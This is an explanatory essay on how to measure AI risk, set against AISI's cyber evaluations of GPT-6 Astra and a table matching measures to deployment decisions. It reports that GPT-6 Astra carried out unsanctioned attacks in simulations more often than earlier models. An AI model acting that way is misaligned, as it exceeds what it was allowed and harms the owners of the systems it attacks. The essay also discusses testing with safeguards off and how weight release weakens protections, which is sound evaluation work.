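AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network with strong security controls in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested all three models without their cyber safeguards and notes that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment.

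A test without safeguards estimates what someone could do with the model if the protections failed, so its result is closer to $W_m$ than to a default score or a frontier score. Treating that result as the risk from the public product would overstate the risk. Testing only with safeguards on would miss what someone who stole the weights might gain.

The cleanest approach is to test both ways. AISI measured the earlier GPT-5.5's cyber capability and then evaluated its safeguards separately, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also tests what models do without being asked. In September 2026 it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Unlike the December result, which concerns the model's abilities, this one concerns its tendencies, and a safeguard against malicious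 users might do little about those.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protections against misuse for external release. Capability results can also trigger new safeguards. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It set out plans to strengthen monitoring, alignment and security.

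Judging whether those safeguards are good enough means judging behaviour after intervention, and the developer largely does this alone. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the decision on GPT-6.1 but argued that a private company shouldn't be responsible for making it. Frontier scores could make this problem worse, because a developer that chose the interventions, the tuning budget and the acceptable capability loss could make many models look correctable. An outside tester would need to settle these choices beforehand and have enough access to apply the interventions itself.

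### Which measure suits which decision

The right measure depends mostly on who can still change the model after the decision.

| Decision | Who can still intervene | Main measure | Also check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a base model | the developer | lowest rate at the capability the product needs | results at a smaller training budget |
| Choosing training data | the developer | rate after the planned post-training | durability, and variation between training runs |
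| Releasing a product through an API | the company | default rate of the whole system, safeguards on | abilities and behaviour with safeguards off |
| Releasing weights | anyone | highest rate that outsiders can reach | default rate for ordinary users |

A developer choosing a base model should test it with the methods and budget it has. A low rate of unsafe behaviour that takes a month of reinforcement learning to reach is irrelevant to a team with the budget for only a system prompt. If the team isn't sure how much work it will do, it should give the default score more weight.

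Training data are harder to test, because developers must train a separate model on each candidate dataset. They will usually have to experiment on small models and hope that the datasets rank the same way for large ones. They should also decide separately about dangerous knowledge and bad dispositions, since the case for leaving harmful text in the data applies, at best, to dispositions.

For a product, the company should test exactly what customers will get, including the system prompt, filters and monitoring. Even if an intervention would give the model an excellent frontier, the model is not ready for release if nobody has applied that intervention. Because the company can correct a product after release, it can accept somewhat more uncertainty than if it were publishing the weights.

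Publishing weights is effectively irreversible, so $W_m$ and durability matter most. Hoscilowicz describes withholding the weights as the only widely deployed way to keep authorised steerability high and unauthorised steerability lower, although people can still misuse a closed model through prompts. The alternatives have problems. Removing dangerous knowledge protects only against the hazards the developer anticipated. Encryption could in principle let people run a model without being able to modify it, but it is orders of magnitude too slow for large models. Developers can also try to make a model lose its general abilities when someone retrains it for harm, but Hoscilowicz considers this a deterrent at best.

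The decision also depends on what people can already download. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A new open model adds much more risk if it would be the first at its level than if an equally capable one is already available and just as easy to misuse. Either way, many who download it will run it unmodified, so the developer still has good reason to make its default behaviour safe.
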